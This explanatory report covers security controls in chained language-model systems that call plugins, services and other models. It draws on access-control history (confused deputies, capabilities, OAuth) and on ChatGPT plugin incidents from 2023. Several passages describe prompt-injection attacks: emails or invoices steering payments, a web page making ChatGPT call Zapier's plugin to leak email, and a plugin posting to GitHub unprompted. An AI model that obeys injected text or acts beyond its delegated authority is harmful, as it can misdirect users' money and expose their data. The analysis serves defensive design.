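# Trust controls in daisy-chained language-model systems: why calls to plugins, outside services and other models often lack explicit security requirements

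## What a chained language-model system is and where trust enters it

A daisy-chained language-model system is software in which the output of one language model triggers a tool, an outside service or another model without a person in between. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot carry out actions such as making a bank transfer. Developers extend it by connecting it to tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a search engine, a company database, a mail program or a payment service. Some tools use language models themselves, and those models call further tools. A hop is the passage of a request from one component to the next.

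The uses are mundane, and some of them involve money. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, has refunds for lost orders among its examples of what a model might do through a tool, and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* mentions creating invoices and sending emails. The security worry about such chains is how little the receiving component may have to go on when a request arrives. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the problem implicit trust. In the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document on the most common standard for connecting models to tools, the definition takes one line: "one agent's output is assumed valid by another without explicit verification". (An agent is a language model that acts through tools.)

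### How a model calls a tool

The developer first writes a description of the tool, giving its name, what it does and which values it needs. The surrounding software sends this description to the model with the user's message. The model may output a tool call, a short structured block containing the name of a tool and a value for each input, such as a weather tool and the city of Paris. The software extracts those values, runs the operation, and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. The model's next output may be an answer for the user or another call, which the software handles the same way. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". Google calls running the function "your responsibility", meaning the developer's.

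An advantage of this arrangement is that ordinary software always sits between the model's output and the operation, and it can refuse a call. But the loop also runs if that software refuses nothing. OpenAI's guide describes five steps: send the model a request with the available tools, receive a call, execute code with the values in the call, send the result back, and receive a final response or more calls. None of these steps checks whether the call should go ahead. The guide's sample code rejects calls to tools whose names it does not recognise and runs the rest. This is teaching code (one version of its email function only prints the message), so it is not a fair basis for judging finished products, but it shows that a chain can work with no check beyond the tool's name.

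OpenAI also offers a "strict mode", which makes the model's calls conform to the format that the developer declared. If a payment tool expects an amount and an account number, strict mode ensures that it gets both. It does not detect a call that pays the wrong company, because that call can have the correct format.

Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own machines rather than the developer's, and a single request can set off several searches before the developer's software receives anything. The developer's code cannot run between those searches, so Anthropic has to do any checking at that point.

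A tool's result usually reaches the model as text, no matter who runs the tool. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the subject of the NSA's guidance, in November 2024. In a typical example from MCP's *Tools* (2026), a weather tool returns a few words giving the temperature and conditions in New York. A server can attach optional labels for the result's intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but none of them records who wrote the text.

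### An office assistant pays an invoice

Suppose a company sets up an office assistant, a language model that works through an employee's inbox. A supplier has written to ask for payment. The assistant reads the email, asks a second model to look up the invoice, and calls an outside payment service to settle it. The employee is at lunch. The chain has three hops:

1. From the supplier's email to the office assistant. The text of the email crosses this hop, including whatever the sender chose to put in it.
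2. From the office assistant to the lookup model, which can search the company's invoice records. A request in plain language goes out, and a paragraph with an amount and an account number comes back.
3. From the office assistant to the payment service, which another company runs. A structured call crosses this hop, with a payee, an account and an amount, and with it goes the credential that opens the company's payment account.

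Each call from one component to another raises the same questions: who is making the request, on whose authority, whether that authority covers this exact action, and whether the receiver can trust the text that came with the request.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so the term covers programs as well as people. Authorization traces the request to a principal, which is the person, program or agent on whose authority it is made, and checks whether that principal may take the exact action requested.

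The word "authorization" is ambiguous, which causes some confusion here. NIST's glossary entry for *authorization* includes both the process of verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity" and the right or permission that somebody has granted. The company gave its office assistant access to the payment account, but no one has verified that the company approves this payment to this supplier. The assistant therefore has authorization only in the sense of a granted right. People who say that an assistant is "authorized to make payments" usually mean that it has been granted this right, but listeners can easily take them to mean that its payments have been verified.

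Trust in the text is separate from trust in the sender's identity and permissions. A plugin, service or model that is authenticated and fully authorized can still pass on forged text.

The sender's name and the claim that the invoice is overdue are both just text in the email. The employee, not the supplier, has authority over the company's money, but the employee only told the assistant to deal with the inbox. If nobody has written down any requirements for the chain, then nobody has settled whether that instruction covers sending 9,000 euros to an account named in an email.

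The lookup model then receives a request in plain language. Nothing in the wording proves that the office assistant sent it, or for which employee. The lookup model searches with its own access to the records, which may be wider than the employee's. An invoice number in the request doesn't help, because anyone can quote a number. (The designers of MCP make this point about the identifiers that servers hand out between calls. In their guidance such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization against it every time. They mark the passage as guidance, without binding force.)

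The account number in the lookup model's answer came from the invoice, which the supplier wrote, but it looks like an internal company record by the time it reaches the office assistant. This is a clear example of what the NSA calls implicit trust.

The payment service has the strongest checks of the three receivers because it must identify the account to charge. It checks the credential, which shows that the request comes from the company but not which employee is behind the payment or that an outside email prompted it. If the credential permits payments in general, the service has no grounds for refusing this one. A careful designer would want answers to four questions at each of the three hops, or twelve answers in all. This chain provides one and perhaps part of another.

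Part of the reason is that older access-control methods, as Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, assume a human who acts, explicit delegation and a fixed set of permissions. The usual systems for delegated access authorize a program to act for a user when they issue its credential. In a chain, nobody knows at that moment which calls will follow, because each one depends on text the model has not yet received.

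### Requirements and advice

A security requirement is a stated condition that a component must meet and that someone can test. For the call to the payment service, the requirement might be that the payment tool refuses any call whose account number is not on the finance department's approved list. A tester can check this by sending a call with an unlisted number. The company might instead respond by adding "be careful with payments" to the assistant's instructions, but that is advice, because there is no comparable test for it.

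According to Muruaga, many deployments put their controls in the model's instructions, such as "always ask before deleting". A model can fail to follow such an instruction, and other text can override it. A control enforced by software outside the model does not depend on the model following instructions.

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words that internet standards documents use to show how strongly a rule binds. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets an implementer do otherwise for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. Bradner also warned that the security effects of skipping a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle", and asked document authors to explain them.

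MCP uses these words, but they have their special meaning only in capitals. The overview of the specification, Model Context Protocol, says applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case and so has only its everyday meaning. The overview also states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles" and that implementers SHOULD build consent and authorization into their own applications. Similarly, the page about tools says there SHOULD be a human who can deny calls.

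The Model Context Protocol does use a capitalised MUST for access control, requiring that servers, the components that offer tools, "implement proper access controls". This wording appears in the launch version, Model Context Protocol (2024), and remains in the version of July 2026. The requirement is as binding as the protocol's vocabulary allows, but it includes no test for compliance, so the receiving component has nothing definite to check. A developer could give the lookup model a single shared password and reasonably argue that this was proper, although the lookup model could still not identify which employee a request was for.

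### Why a missing check turns into harm

Missing checks are dangerous mainly because prompt injection can make a component produce requests its owner did not want. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The attacker needs no account or password, only a way to put text where the model will read it, such as an email.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues against security engineers' tendency to see prompt injection as another case of SQL injection. In SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, an attacker types something into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Developers can fix this properly by passing the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never become a command. A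 language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and the supplier's email. David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an older term for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

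The case has not weakened since that article appeared in December 2025. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, which should worry anyone who hopes to remove the weakness through training. A large collection of attacks can apparently consist of the same attack repeated.

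The harm an injection can do depends on what the model can reach. For a system that calls tools, David C describes the worst-case impact as giving the attacker direct access to those tools. In the example, the supplier cannot log in to the company's payment account but can send an email to the office assistant, which can make payments. Muruaga concludes that injection is a problem of authorization as well as model behaviour, since an agent without a tool for sending messages out cannot leak documents through one, whatever text it has read.

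That is right about a single agent's actions, but a chain complicates it. The lookup model cannot pay anyone, but a doctored invoice could still change the account number in its answer, and the office assistant, which can make payments, would then send the money to the wrong place. Similarly, in one of David C's examples, a system that scores job applications cannot hire anybody, yet hidden text in a CV can get its author an interview if the recruiter believes the score. Reducing a component's authority therefore protects the chain only to the extent that the next component treats its output as untrusted. Muruaga's design accounts for this by counting model outputs, tool results and messages from other agents as untrusted, to be "treated as data, never as authorization".

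David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, and repeats a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the office assistant would lose the payment tool as soon as it opened the supplier's email. That is a considerable drawback, because the company wanted the assistant to pay invoices that arrive by email, and a person would now have to approve each one. The rule would also have to cover other models' output. The supplier wrote the invoice as well as the email, so an assistant that read only the lookup model's summary would still be acting on the supplier's words.

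## Access-control problems known before language models, 1975 to 2022

Most of the failures possible in the invoice chain had already occurred on older computers. In the 1970s, many customers often shared one machine. Its operating system, the software that runs other programs and controls their access to files, had to keep one customer's programs away from another's data. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for doing this. Security engineers still use them, and two, least privilege and complete mediation, apply directly to chains.

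### Least privilege and complete mediation

Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

Under least privilege, the lookup model in the invoice chain could read this supplier's invoices and nothing else in the archive, and the office assistant's credential would cover one payment to one payee. Because nobody knows in advance which calls will follow, permissions in a chain would have to change from task to task, which is much more work than setting up an account once.

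Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this rule that a system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, and that engineers should be suspicious of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since. The invoice chain falls short on both points because the lookup model cannot identify its caller and the payment service relies on an earlier result, the company's one-time decision to give the assistant a credential.

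A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because users soon complain if a programmer forgets to permit something legitimate, whereas a system seems to work normally if the programmer forgets to forbid something harmful. OpenAI's sample code follows this principle for tool names but not for the values inside a call.

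Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review the design again. That makes the principles advice, not security requirements. Testing whether the lookup model has only the privileges it needs requires a written list of those privileges.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A system can check every access and still give the wrong person access. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details.

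Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in SYSX. Tymshare allowed this by giving the compiler a "home files license", a permission to write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were also in that directory.

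The loss then took four steps:

1. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging information.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. It had, so the operating system opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging information over the billing records, which Tymshare lost.

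The check in the third step worked as designed. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, but the customer did not. The operating system checked the compiler's permission because the compiler made the request, even though the customer had chosen the file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who started it and the license from Tymshare. The compiler needed the license only for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file.

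The obvious repairs don't work. Restricting the compiler to the customer's own directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from SYSX would block people with proper access who might want output there, and the programmers had written the code before the name SYSX existed. Barring it from the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. According to Hardy, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the license.

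Developers of chained systems can easily repeat this. Suppose a company gives a payment tool to an assistant that has summarised emails for a year without trouble. The part that reads email hasn't changed, but a forged email can now cause a wrong payment as well as a wrong summary.

Tymshare's own repair was a new command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. The compiler could then ask for the billing file on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

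### Requests that carry their own authority

Hardy concluded that the system should have used capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler has a separate capability for the statistics file. The compiler uses one of the two for each write, so the operating system doesn't need to look up who is asking. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

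The usual alternative is an access control list, which is attached to a file and names the people who may use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why such lists are prone to confused deputies. The name of a file is separate from the permission to use it, so one party can supply the name while another party's permission opens the file. They call permission "ambient authority" when it applies to a program's requests without the program having to select it. The compiler's license was ambient because it applied to any request for a file in SYSX, whatever the reason.

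Capabilities have problems of their own, and Saltzer and Schroeder had already listed three of them:

- **Revocation.** If Doe gives Smith a capability and later regrets it, Doe cannot disable the copy, because Smith may have stored it anywhere.
- **Propagation.** Smith can pass copies to other people without Doe's knowledge.
- **Review.** To find out who can reach a file, Doe would have to search the whole system for copies.

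Miller and colleagues answer the first objection, about revocation, with a go-between. Doe gives Smith a capability for a small program that forwards requests to the file. When Doe switches the program off, Smith loses access, and so does anyone Smith passed the capability to. They answer the objection about propagation by noting that, in the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so the owner can prevent a leak by never connecting the two. Both answers are good, though the first was not entirely new. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a similar go-between in 1975 and thought it solved revocation but helped only slightly with propagation and review.

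In a mailing-list message titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, after the paper of the same name, Gutmann (2015) complains that anyone can "demolish" myths by picking examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. This is a little unfair, since people did build capability systems. Hardy reports that his company's were usually smaller than comparable systems based on lists, and also fast, though he was describing his employer's product.

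A more serious objection is that a badly written deputy can still be confused, because it may hold the requester's capability and use its own by mistake. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks and showed that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. Miller and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a program with a ring of labelled keys is no safer if it tries every key in every lock. Capabilities let a programmer write a deputy that keeps its authorities separate, but the programmer still has to do so.

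Confused deputies are also hard to test for. Miller (2019) wrote in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, part of a discussion among capability researchers, that he knew of no automated system for spotting likely confused deputies. He suspected this was because most formal descriptions of access control cannot express the problem. A customer who wanted to require a supplier's software to be free of confused deputies would therefore have struggled to specify how to check for them.

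### Websites and phone apps

Cross-site request forgery is the web's version of the compiler story. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests so that the customer doesn't have to log in each time. If the customer then opens a malicious page on another site, that page can make the browser send the bank a payment request. The browser attaches the cookie, the bank recognises its customer, and the payment goes through. The cookie is ambient authority. It identifies the customer but does not show which site's page prompted the request.

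The usual defence is for the bank to put a secret random value in its own forms and refuse any payment request without it. Other sites cannot read the value, so they cannot include it. This resembles a capability, because the request must carry something that only a legitimate page could have supplied.

The same problem arose with smartphone apps. On Android in 2011, users approved each app's permissions, such as using the camera or sending text messages, when they installed it. Android apps can also send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for one without it.

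Felt and colleagues collected 872 Android apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Every Android app includes a file that declares its permissions and the entry points through which other apps can call it. From these files, they found that 320 apps, or 37%, had sensitive permissions and an entry point open to any other app. These apps were not necessarily vulnerable, because an app can also check its caller while it is running. Such checks seem to have been rare, since only one of 50 randomly chosen apps with public entry points used one to protect the types of entry point in the study.

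For the core apps, they built a tool that searched the code for paths from a public entry point to a protected function of the phone, then confirmed the results by building working attacks. They found 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 apps, present on every Android 2.2 phone, and thought their tool had probably missed others. One was in the Settings app, which turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it a message. It never checked where the message came from, so any app could send one and change these settings without the user's permission.

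Felt and colleagues did not expect app developers to fix this. They wrote that most developers are not security experts and that the consequences do not fall on the app whose permissions are used. The same incentive exists in a chain of models if another company runs the lookup model, because that company loses nothing when a wrong account number sends someone else's money to the wrong place.

Their defence, IPC Inspection, therefore works in the operating system and needs no goodwill from developers. (IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages between programs.) When an app receives a message, the operating system cuts its permissions down to those it has in common with the sender. If P(R) is the set of permissions of the requesting app R, and P(D) that of the deputy D, then after a message from R to D:

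P(D) after = P(D) before ∩ P(R)

The rule also applies along a chain. If R sends a message to D and D then sends one to a third app, the third app keeps only the permissions that all three have. In tests on a modified version of Android, the rule stopped every attack the researchers had found.

Willison and Bista's rule for language models, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the information, is much the same idea as IPC Inspection on phones, which can require an app to have permissions it doesn't use itself. An app called Beer Cloud, for example, identified beers by their barcodes but called a separate app to scan them. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would have needed permission to use the camera, even though only the scanning app used it. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 either called other apps in this way or deliberately offered them services, and their developers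 might have had to make changes. Felt and colleagues suggested that the phone could ask the user for temporary permission in such cases, but this would bring back interruptions that the user may have hoped to avoid.

Another limitation of IPC Inspection is that an app loses permissions when it receives a request but not when it receives a reply. This matters more for chains than it did for phones. Felt and colleagues knew that a malicious reply could cause harm, but they considered this uncommon, and a stricter rule would have broken ordinary apps. For example, Beer Cloud would have lost access to the user's location as soon as the scanner returned a barcode. In the invoice chain, however, the doctored account number reaches the office assistant in the lookup model's reply, so IPC Inspection would do nothing about it.

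### OAuth and the services that hold everyone's tokens

A deputy on the internet also needs access to its user's accounts. The simplest way to grant it is to share the password, but this gives the deputy full access, which the user can revoke only by changing the password. OAuth, the protocol that most online services adopted instead, lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password.

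Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, describe how this works for trigger-action services. These carry out rules such as "if I post a picture to Instagram, save it to my Dropbox account", and so are an early form of daisy chain, with fixed rules where a model would now be. To connect a user's storage account, for example, the two services go through these steps:

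1. The trigger-action service's developers register it with the storage service, which issues an identifier and a secret.
2. When a user wants to connect the two, the trigger-action service sends the user to the storage service with a request for a certain scope, the set of actions and resources it would like to have.
3. The user logs in at the storage service and approves the scope. The storage service sends a short code back to the trigger-action service.
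4. The trigger-action service exchanges the code, together with its identifier and secret, for an access token. It presents this token with every later request.

The trigger-action service never sees the password, and the scope is meant to limit what it can do. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same research, examined how well these limits worked in practice on IFTTT ("If This Then That"), then one of the most popular trigger-action services. The researchers went through the approval process for 128 of the online services that IFTTT could connect to. Of these, 101 gave a good or acceptable explanation of the access that IFTTT wanted. But 122 let the user only accept or refuse the whole request, with no option to grant less access.

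For 107 of the 128, the requested scope had an uninformative name such as "ifttt", so the request did not make clear what the token would permit. Fernandes and colleagues therefore obtained tokens with the same privileges as IFTTT's and used them to test 941 functions across 24 services. For 18 of the services (75%), the token permitted operations that IFTTT did not need for anything it offered. These were 10 of the 16 services that controlled physical devices and all 8 of the others. The 24 were not a random sample of the 297 services on IFTTT, so the percentage may not hold for the rest, but the researchers regard their results as a lower bound within the sample.

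IFTTT's token could delete Google Drive files, even though IFTTT had decided not to offer deletion because it was too risky. MyFox, a home security system, had no scopes, so a token for arming the alarm could also stop the cameras from recording. In the 2018 paper, Fernandes and colleagues looked briefly at seven trigger-action services, including Zapier and Microsoft Flow, and concluded that the services' shared design would expose every user's tokens to an attacker who broke in. IFTTT alone had 11 million users. The paper examines what an intruder could do and does not report an actual theft of IFTTT's tokens.

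Fernandes and colleagues give two reasons for the over-broad tokens. First, online services offer coarse scopes because they design them for every kind of customer. Second, a trigger-action service asks for permission once per account, to cover every rule the user might create later, because asking for each rule would annoy people. This concern is reasonable, since users who face too many prompts may stop reading them. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles for a similar reason.

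Even with better scopes, OAuth access tokens would still pose a problem because they are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the office assistant passes its token to another model, the receiving service cannot distinguish the new holder from the old one, and the token still grants the same access. The token also doesn't show which instruction led to the call. Later techniques (macaroons, token exchange and sender-bound tokens) each address part of this problem.

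Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, counts OAuth tokens as a kind of capability, but a bearer token like the one IFTTT held for Google Drive lacks much of the protection that capabilities are meant to provide. That token gave access to the user's files in general, and each request named the particular file separately. Miller and colleagues blame this separation of name and authority for confused deputies.

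Fernandes and colleagues built a remedy that gives each rule its own token, valid for one function and, if necessary, one value, such as setting a thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The trigger-action service must also prove that the trigger has just occurred. For the rule "if there is smoke, turn off the oven", the oven's service rejects the command unless it comes with a recent signed statement from the smoke alarm's service. A broad token still exists, but it stays on the user's device, which uses it to fetch the narrow ones without prompting the user. The extra checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and reduced the number of rules the system could handle by 2.5%.

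The online services would have had to change their software to support this, although the researchers wrote a library that reduced the work to about one line of code. Language models pose a more serious problem, because the scheme requires the user to write a rule in advance that specifies which event should lead to which action. An employee who tells an assistant to deal with the inbox has written no such rule, so there is nothing from which to make the narrow token.

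### When the deputy is a language model

Quarkslab, a security company, argues that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". Its example is a medical chatbot with a tool that returned records for any patient number the model supplied, so one patient could obtain another's records. A stricter instruction to the model helped only until injected text bypassed it. The lasting fix was to make the tool check that the number belonged to the logged-in patient. An even simpler version took the number from the login, so the model no longer supplied it.

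This repair is sound wherever the surrounding software already has the right value. It helps less with the invoice, because the login identifies the employee but does not supply the payee's account number. The company would need something like the finance department's approved list for that, and somebody has to maintain the list.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, also regard who may do what, and on whose authority, as an old question. The new problem, in their view, is that an attacker can take over the component that exercises the authority just by getting it to read some text. They criticise the habit of giving an agent a single broad bearer token that it passes on unchanged to other agents and tools. Both work for a company that sells controls of this kind, but their criticism follows from earlier findings about tokens.

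Language models differ from older cases such as Tymshare's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics for Tymshare and which wrote debugging information for the customer. They lacked only a way to pass that knowledge to the operating system, and capabilities would have provided one. As David C pointed out, a language model has no such division between the employee's instruction and the supplier's email. The company using the assistant could give it a separate capability for each purpose, but if the model chooses which one to use, the supplier's email can influence the choice.

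The customer at Tymshare could influence only the name of a file. Android apps accepted messages at entry points that their developers had declared, so Felt and colleagues could trace the paths from those entry points through the code. A model accepts ordinary language, and tracing paths through code does not show which texts can lead to a payment, so a cautious tester has to assume that any text the model reads could lead it to call any of its tools.

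Dantuluri and Sundi build this assumption into their test of a well-governed system, which requires that the agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. The office assistant would fail this test if the employee had meant it to pay only genuine invoices, because its credential lets it pay anyone.

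## Chatbot plugins and the first warnings, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, OpenAI began letting outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT through add-ons called plugins. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), listed twelve companies that had built the first ones, including the travel site Expedia and Zapier, a service that lets an event in one app trigger an action in another. A user could turn on several plugins for the same conversation, and ChatGPT chose which to call.

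OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. OpenAI limited its own web-browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms, but other companies' plugins could do much more. OpenAI noted that this restriction on its own plugin reduced some risks without eliminating them.

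### The manifest and its authentication setting

*Plugins (deprecated)*, a page from one of OpenAI's code repositories, lists three parts of a plugin: a service that the developer runs, a technical description of the requests it accepts, and a manifest. The manifest was a short file with the plugin's name, contact details, an authentication setting and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. ChatGPT added the second description to the conversation, and the model relied on it when choosing a plugin.

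OpenAI's sample manifest, for a plugin that manages to-do lists, sets authentication to "none". Witivio's *Plugin Creation Process*, another company's documentation for manifests of this kind, lists four possible settings:

- With "none", the service accepts requests from anyone.
- With service-level authentication, ChatGPT sends a secret that it shares with the plugin's developer. The secret shows that ChatGPT is calling, but not for which user.
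- With user-level authentication, each user supplies a token of their own.
- With OAuth, the user logs in to the service and approves a scope.

"None" is a sensible choice for public information. The travel site Kayak used it for flight searches, which anyone can make on its website. Even OAuth, the strongest of the four, does not show whether the user wanted a particular call.

Some developers found the settings confusing. In *Service level authentication*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wanted only ChatGPT to be able to call a plugin, but could not work out how to start the set-up that the documentation described.

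*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) describes what OpenAI required of plugin developers. Plugins had to use encrypted connections, authenticate users if they acted on a user's behalf, and ask for confirmation before requests that might change a user's data. OpenAI also restricted each plugin to its own internet domain and said it would remove plugins that changed after approval. It only suggested that developers limit the rate of requests, and it published its servers' addresses so that developers could refuse calls from elsewhere. Developers ran the plugins on their own machines and were responsible for authenticating both ChatGPT and its users.

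Some of these rules were proper security requirements. For example, a tester could send a request to delete a file and see whether the plugin asked for confirmation. But none of the rules required a plugin to check what had prompted a request, and a plugin could hardly have done so, because almost everything it received came through ChatGPT.

### A web page that reached the user's email

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from one plugin could make ChatGPT call another. He describes two cases in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog, Embrace the Red. In the harmless case, a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and the page's text caused it to search for flights with Expedia's plugin. In the serious case, a web page caused ChatGPT to call Zapier's plugin, which the user had allowed to read their email. Information from the email could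 then reach the page's author.

Nothing in the chain checked whether the user had asked for the email. ChatGPT moved from one plugin to the other without asking the user to confirm, and Zapier's plugin received a valid request with the user's valid credential. Rehberger called the attack Cross Plugin Request Forgery, after cross-site request forgery. ChatGPT corresponds to the bank customer's browser and Zapier's access to the cookie.

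Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, described the first working demonstration he had seen of private data being stolen through ChatGPT plugins. In *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, a Tom's Hardware reporter reproduced the flight search with a copy of a Tom's Hardware article.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Rehberger pointed out that a simple link in the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker could get ChatGPT to open it. The fix was sound but protected only Zapier's users. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for all plugins, and he called for a "security contract" defining each party's responsibilities. He had found little or no guidance on which threats ChatGPT handled and which ones plugin developers had to handle.

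OpenAI then published a rule that its store would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation. In a later Embrace the Red post, *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger reported that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing the rule. Of the 445 plugins in the store, 51 used OAuth, which suggested that they acted for users or had access to private data. He tried a few of them and found more with the same weakness. One, Chat with Code, could make all of a user's private GitHub code public. He had contacted OpenAI at least four times, with little response.

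OpenAI removed Chat with Code for breaking the plugin store's rule on asking for confirmation, but only after a public complaint. A ChatGPT user had reported that the plugin had posted something on GitHub unprompted, apparently by accident. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI removed it a few hours after the case reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

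The confirmation rule also had a gap. As Iqbal and colleagues describe it, the rule covered requests that might alter a user's data, so it did not apply to reading an email. Zapier's original plugin could therefore have authenticated its users, confirmed every change and still leaked their email. For a bank, the main danger is usually a forged request that changes something, because a malicious page normally cannot read the bank's reply. ChatGPT, however, received what the plugins returned and, as Rehberger warned, could pass it on in several ways.

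### A study of the plugin store

Rehberger looked at a few powerful plugins. Iqbal and colleagues examined the store more systematically, starting with 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023 and adding a few later ones. They first listed the ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, drawing on earlier research into phones, websites and smart homes. They then read each plugin's manifest and interface description by hand. If a plugin seemed capable of one of the attacks, they installed and tested it. They revised their list as they went and finished at the end of July.

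The list covers three relationships: between plugins and users, plugins and the platform, and one plugin and another. The largest classes concern users, with 37 plugins that had the potential to manipulate them, 35 that could harvest their data and 27 that could take over their accounts on other services. On the platform side, six plugins could take control of the ChatGPT session. Twelve could capture requests meant for another plugin, and 14 could capture all requests on a topic.

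These counts cover what plugins could do and are not evidence of bad intentions. Any plugin that manages someone's GitHub account could misuse that access if its developer were dishonest or an intruder broke in. The researchers did not attack anyone, and they point out that bugs or careless design could explain what they found. They left the count blank for some classes, such as plugins that favour their business partners, so those classes remain conjecture.

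In the tests, AMZPRO, a plugin for writing product descriptions, made ChatGPT answer in English for the rest of a session, even when the user wrote in another language and was not using the plugin. Expedia's plugin description instructed the model to "ALWAYS" use the plugin for travel, and when two rival travel plugins were also installed, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one the user preferred. Another plugin asked users for the passwords or private keys to their servers. A longer version of the paper, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), describes a plugin for exporting conversations that received login details because the conversation contained them.

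The most relevant risk for chained systems is that one plugin can influence the requests sent to another, for example by returning altered data that ChatGPT then passes on. The doctored account number in the invoice chain works this way. The researchers counted two plugins capable of this, but they illustrate seven other risks with worked examples and not this one, so their evidence for it is weaker than for AMZPRO or Expedia.

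They trace several of the problems to running all plugins in the same conversation, which let the plugins work together but also exposed each one's text to the others. Their main suggestion is to run each plugin separately, with a defined protocol for what may pass between them, as browsers do with websites. This would be a considerable change to the platform that a single developer could not make.

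OpenAI thanked the researchers but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues also put users and plugins at risk. At least one plugin developer had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it. Developers could not repair the platform, and OpenAI did not regard the risk to users as its own, which is similar to the incentive that Felt and colleagues described on phones.

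### Flaws in LangChain and in account linking

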